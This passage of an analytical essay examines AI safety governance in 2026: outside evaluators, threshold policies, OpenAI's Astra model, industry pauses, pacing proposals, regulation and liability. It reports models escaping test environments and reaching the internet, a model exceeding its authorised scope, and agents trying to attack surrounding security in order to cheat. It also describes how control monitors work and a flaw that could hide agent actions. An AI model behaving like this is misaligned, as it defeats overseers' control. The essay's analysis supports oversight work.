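| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read the staff's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's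 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The four assessors also have different jobs. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an assessment. He welcomes the programme as a whole, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he concludes, correctly on the published terms, that it does not meet Altman's promise.

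Anthropic has come closer, but only with METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, has a narrower assignment and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture is a more awkward choice because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

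In November, METR published two reports based on this sort of access. It had begun the work before the September pledge, on similar terms. METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

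Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable worry, but the cuts also suit a company with rivals, and an outsider can't tell how much safety and competition each influenced the decision.

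The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing this. Outsiders can therefore now use a frontier company's private data to contradict it in public, although readers have to take much of the evidence on trust.

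### Did outside work reach the companies?

Papers and reports make AI safer only if someone who builds the models uses them. *Influence* here means that companies building frontier models have adopted a method or practice. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, doubted that the field had much influence, pointing out that a widely publicised letter calling for a pause had done nothing to slow development. He is right about the letter, but companies have adopted other ideas from the field.

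The most successful AI safety technique is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. University researchers had tried similar methods for years, but in 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including safety researchers, got the method to work with modern neural networks. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and its main competitors adopted it too.

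The method spread quickly because it made the models more useful as well as better behaved. Like the inflammation caused by early mRNA, the hazard had to be reduced before companies could offer a product that people would buy. Some critics think the method did more to speed up AI than to make it safe, because ChatGPT's success drew in so much investment. This is hard to settle, since companies would probably have found another way to make their models follow instructions, though perhaps later.

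Safety policies for frontier models more clearly came from outside the companies. These documents state which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, then part of Christiano's non-profit, advised Anthropic on the first one, published in September 2023, and released a general description of the idea a week later. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with such policies included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Governments deserve part of the credit, because 16 companies had promised at a government-hosted summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies.

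A third idea is AI control, which means using an AI safely even if it is trying to get around its developers' rules. Redwood Research studied how to do this in 2023. One method is to have a weaker but more trusted model check the AI's work and send suspicious cases to a person. Anthropic and OpenAI now both monitor their own agents. In 2026 each company let outsiders attack its monitoring systems for three weeks. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and one employee each from METR and Redwood did it at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses.

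Redwood doesn't deserve all the credit for the monitoring, because companies have long watched their computer networks for intruders and might have extended the practice to AI anyway. But only nine of the 2,328 conference papers are about control, so counting papers alone would have missed one of the subjects on which outsiders work most closely with companies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) influenced the field by helping to popularise terms that are now standard, such as "alignment". Its technical work was mostly mathematical theory, and in 2020 it reported that the main research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Companies don't appear to use that research to train their models.

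### Should safety researchers work inside the companies?

People who favour joining a company argue that a researcher there can test an idea on the newest model and, if it works, help put it into the next one. DuPont's history offers some support, since its scientists persuaded its managers to back limits on CFCs, but the threat of regulation helped make the managers listen.

The main objection to doing safety work inside companies is that employees can't make their managers listen. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so he had evidently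 not given up on working inside companies.

Some critics argue that safety staff make a dangerous business look responsible or help it sell more. Whether this outweighs the good they do depends on what the company would do without them. If it would build the same models anyway, it is better to have people there looking for the dangers. If it would struggle to recruit engineers or win customers without a safety team, people who join that team may speed up the development they worry about. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff supported Altman in 2023, which suggests that employees could slow a company down by leaving together, but no safety team has come close to doing that.

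The case for working inside an AI company is strong for research that needs unreleased models or a lot of computing power. It is much weaker for checking whether a company's claims are true, because an honest employee still may not be free to publish the answer. But even outside evaluators depend on people inside the company, who can tell them what their evaluations have missed.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

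## Whether companies, governments and non-profits act on extreme AI risks

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies went on building more capable models. Perhaps their heads didn't mean what they signed, or perhaps they thought someone would build the technology anyway and that they would be more careful than most.

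An organisation can acknowledge a risk, measure it, or give something up to reduce it. Its willingness to give something up is better evidence of how seriously it takes the risk, because acknowledging and measuring a risk require fairly little sacrifice. Exxon measured global warming well but gave up nothing, while DuPont gave up CFCs once it had a replacement to sell.

### How a threshold policy works

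A threshold policy states what a company will do if one of its models turns out to have a dangerous ability. It is supposed to link the company's measurements of risk to what the company gives up. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early defence of these policies, treats them as conditional pauses. A company that stops only when a model shows a particular ability can point to the harm it is preventing, which makes the idea easier to take seriously than a general call to stop.

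OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. The process has four steps:

1. OpenAI tests a model during development and before release, and tries to bring out everything it can do.
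2. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, compares the results with two thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to severe harm much easier. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new one.
3. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs them while it is still developing the model, even if it never plans a release.
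4. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. It had not yet specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, raised this problem and argued that the framework commits the company to little, partly because it does not say clearly how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, but OpenAI must announce the change and remain more careful than the rival.

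### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first applied the Critical rules to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

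OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark in which models must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

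Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. During that time OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and held back larger runs for future versions, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI could defend not halting completely by saying that it hadn't yet rated the model Critical, and that the safeguards were ready by the time it did.

The safeguards improved. On OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with a cyberattack, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, the older model tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. At first OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. The policy produced real safety work, but OpenAI,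 which wanted to sell the model, had written the threshold, run the tests, set the standard for the safeguards and decided that it had met that standard.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But it also makes a pause least likely when the race is close.

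In return, Anthropic promised more measurement, including regular public reports on the risks of its models. The first results were mixed. METR reviewed the part of the February report about AI speeding up AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

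### What the companies stopped in 2026

The companies nonetheless gave up some time and money later that year. These are the main cases:

| Company | What it held back | What had happened before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | The same | Until 28 August |
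| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier kinds of training | Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI still cited it as held back in November |

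*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the August pause to the model that had escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Astra results as a second reason. Before the escape, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all such training and testing of its stronger models. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

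KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the September pause was the second in three months. OpenAI used the time to let teams of its own agents try to break out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The pause was short, but OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, which could have caused another breach, before it resumed training.

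OpenAI still put a new model rated Critical online four days after it announced the September pause, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). Le Recul is a small French site, so the report needs confirmation.

### Amodei's essay and the search for a common limit

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) points out that Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and asked everyone else for the other two.

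Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. A few days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, so he was arguing that each company should decide for itself whether to slow down. That approach would avoid a deal among a few companies that might also benefit them commercially, but it would not reduce their fear of falling behind.

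METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation and thought Anthropic's use of AI in its own research was probably responsible for much of the change. The finding was awkward for Amodei. ETV Bharat notes that METR was collecting its data when he called for a slowdown, and that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest sale of shares to the public ever.

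OpenAI made the most specific proposal for an industry limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limit partly on how well a model predicts text, measured before the later stages of training. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity is the average loss over text it has not trained on, so a lower score means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token. A recent model scored 0.76, which corresponds to about 47%.

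Pachocki reported that his company's models had started producing groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76, which nobody had predicted, and he expected more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He wanted developers to agree on a score that none would go below until they had met a concrete goal for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from his data that the score had fallen by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the sudden change might come from how OpenAI had measured the score. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the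 sample of text was small.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own scores but objected to using them as the basis of a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its log-perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

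| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He preferred a combination of measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

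In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a limit on log-perplexity would be better than nothing but worse than other options, partly because companies could get round it. For instance, a model that had never seen the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be very capable. Pachocki had admitted several of the weaknesses and asked for other measurements, so the two companies' positions were closer than their exchange suggests. Both companies had given away data that rivals could use, but by early December they had not announced a common limit.

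### Concern or self-protection?

These events could mean that the companies are genuinely worried about extreme risks and act on them when they can, or that they react to embarrassing incidents, the threat of lawsuits and what their rivals do.

The timing mostly supports the view that the companies acted to protect themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic made their largest changes after their models had broken into other people's systems. In February, before any such incident, Anthropic weakened its promise. Break-ins also bring legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, was investigating the leading companies, and California later sued OpenAI. Even a company that cared only about profit would have wanted to secure its training systems.

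But incidents can also change what people believe. An engineer who had thought such an escape was years away had good reason to be more worried in August than in June, just as DuPont's managers had good reason to take new measurements seriously. OpenAI also acted on the Astra tests before that model had hurt anyone. The cost of monitoring continues after the publicity ends.

The shelved release is the best evidence of concern, because OpenAI gave up a product after internal tests rather than after an accident involving that model. But the tests had found that the model tended to exceed its authority, a problem that had just caused the company a lot of trouble. OpenAI's November chart also included a GPT-6.2, so the company had not stopped developing the series.

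OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from the same month, suggests that some of the changes may last. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. So far, the companies have accepted delays of days or weeks and some higher costs, but none has given up its competitive position because of a danger that had not yet materialised.

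### Which government rules can anyone enforce?

Governments have also said that the risk is real. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the US and China, joined the EU in a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the US then set up institutes to measure the danger. Their rules vary much more:

| Measure | Extreme risks it covers | Enforcement |
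|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's 2025 law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
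| New York's law, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access | None |
| US–China dialogue | AI incidents and other dangers the two governments agree to discuss | None |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it and order the company to reduce the model's risks. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies with such models must test for these risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The powers are too new to have much of a record. They are also clearer for models on sale in Europe than for those a company uses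 only internally, and companies now use some of the most capable models internally for months.

The Californian law mainly makes companies publish a safety policy, follow it and report dangerous incidents. This lets a court enforce what was a voluntary threshold policy. But a $1 million fine is trivial for a frontier company, and the law applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. IT之家 reports that, according to Kaplan, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. If his figure counts every stage of training, as the law does, most of them fall below the law's threshold. President Trump has also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

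His own approach is voluntary. Six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House on 29 September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors to review the results. At a later meeting, the companies agreed to have the internal team and auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, as Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports.

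Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. It may still have some legal force, because the FTC can act against a company that deceives the public. A company that promised an audit and secretly skipped it could face FTC action, but one that openly withdrew from the accord probably would not.

In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The conservative site describes the president as unwilling to let politics slow the industry while the US is racing China.

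The US government could do more if it wanted to. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it could already make American AI companies slow down with very little preparation, starting with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those the companies use only internally. Preparing first would make this cheaper and more effective. The government does seem able to do this in practice, since few American companies develop frontier models and their data centres are hard to hide. It is less clear whether existing law would allow it.

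The dialogue with China, which the two governments agreed on in September, includes a channel for reporting AI incidents. This could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either country to give anything up. Of these governments, only the EU, which has few frontier companies to lose, has accepted much risk to its own industry to regulate frontier AI.

### Industry's influence on the rules

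For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control over what information officials receive, which is easy when only the companies can study their newest models. These are experts' impressions and don't measure how many laws companies have changed, and a weak law isn't proof that companies weakened it.

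In 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as "high-risk" while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 the Californian legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic secured some changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it, saying it was aimed at large models whether or not people used them for anything risky, so lobbying may not have decided the matter. The following year he signed a milder law, which Anthropic had endorsed.

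Companies now spend heavily on elections too. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety as an argument for rules that keep out smaller competitors, according to Baker Botts. Both kinds of influence are plausible, and a company can seek strict rules on one subject and weak ones on another.

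### What warnings and outside reviews changed

Non-profits and employees have been the most willing to say the risk is extreme. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including leading AI researchers. No government has adopted the ban, and frontier companies continued their work, as they had after the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

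Employees have sometimes had more success with narrower demands. OpenAI used to make departing staff give up their shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there and later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign in 2024, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from them. Kokotajlo and 12 others then published a letter asking AI companies to protect people who raise concerns about risks. California's law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter may have helped, but legislators had other reasons to protect whistleblowers.

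Reviews have the clearest effects when they find a particular fault. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two non-profits had not checked the fixes.

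It is harder to show that METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had any effect. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as meaning that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised new safety and security measures, but did not announce a slowdown. A company gives up little by fixing a flaw in a monitoring system but could lose the lead by slowing its research, so it isn't surprising that outsiders have had more success asking for fixes.

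### Who would pay for a very large loss?

A company has too little reason to prevent a disaster if it could never pay for the damage. Better liability rules or compulsory insurance might help, but neither is close to covering the largest losses AI could cause.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. But the EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, so from 9 December 2026 a maker may have to pay for injuries from a defective AI system even if the maker was not careless. These rules help individual victims but can't make a company pay more than it owns. In the US, Baker Botts reports that the Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

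Insurers have mostly tried to limit what they might owe. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new risks from AI, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for legal claims. OpenAI defines severe harm as starting at hundreds of billions of dollars, so this insurance would cover well under 1% of it. In 1957, American reactor owners' insurance would likewise have covered only a small part of the damage from a severe accident.

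The next month the newspaper reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard contracts for the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can cover one customer's large loss with other customers' premiums, but they are much more afraid of a fault in a widely used model that harms thousands of customers at once. A few specialist firms sell cover for mistakes by AI systems, but typically for tens of millions of dollars at most.

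In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when a company causes a small accident, courts should also make it pay for having risked a related disaster. Suppose a system is 100 times more likely to cause a minor accident than a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the company had to pay an extra $10 billion after each minor accident, its expected extra payments would equal the expected harm from the disaster, and it would have a reason to prevent both.

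A court would have to estimate those odds, which even specialists can't do with much confidence. American judges also usually object to punitive damages that are many times the actual harm, and the company would need to have the $10 billion. The rule would be easiest to try after something like the Hugging Face breach, which did limited damage but showed that much worse was possible.
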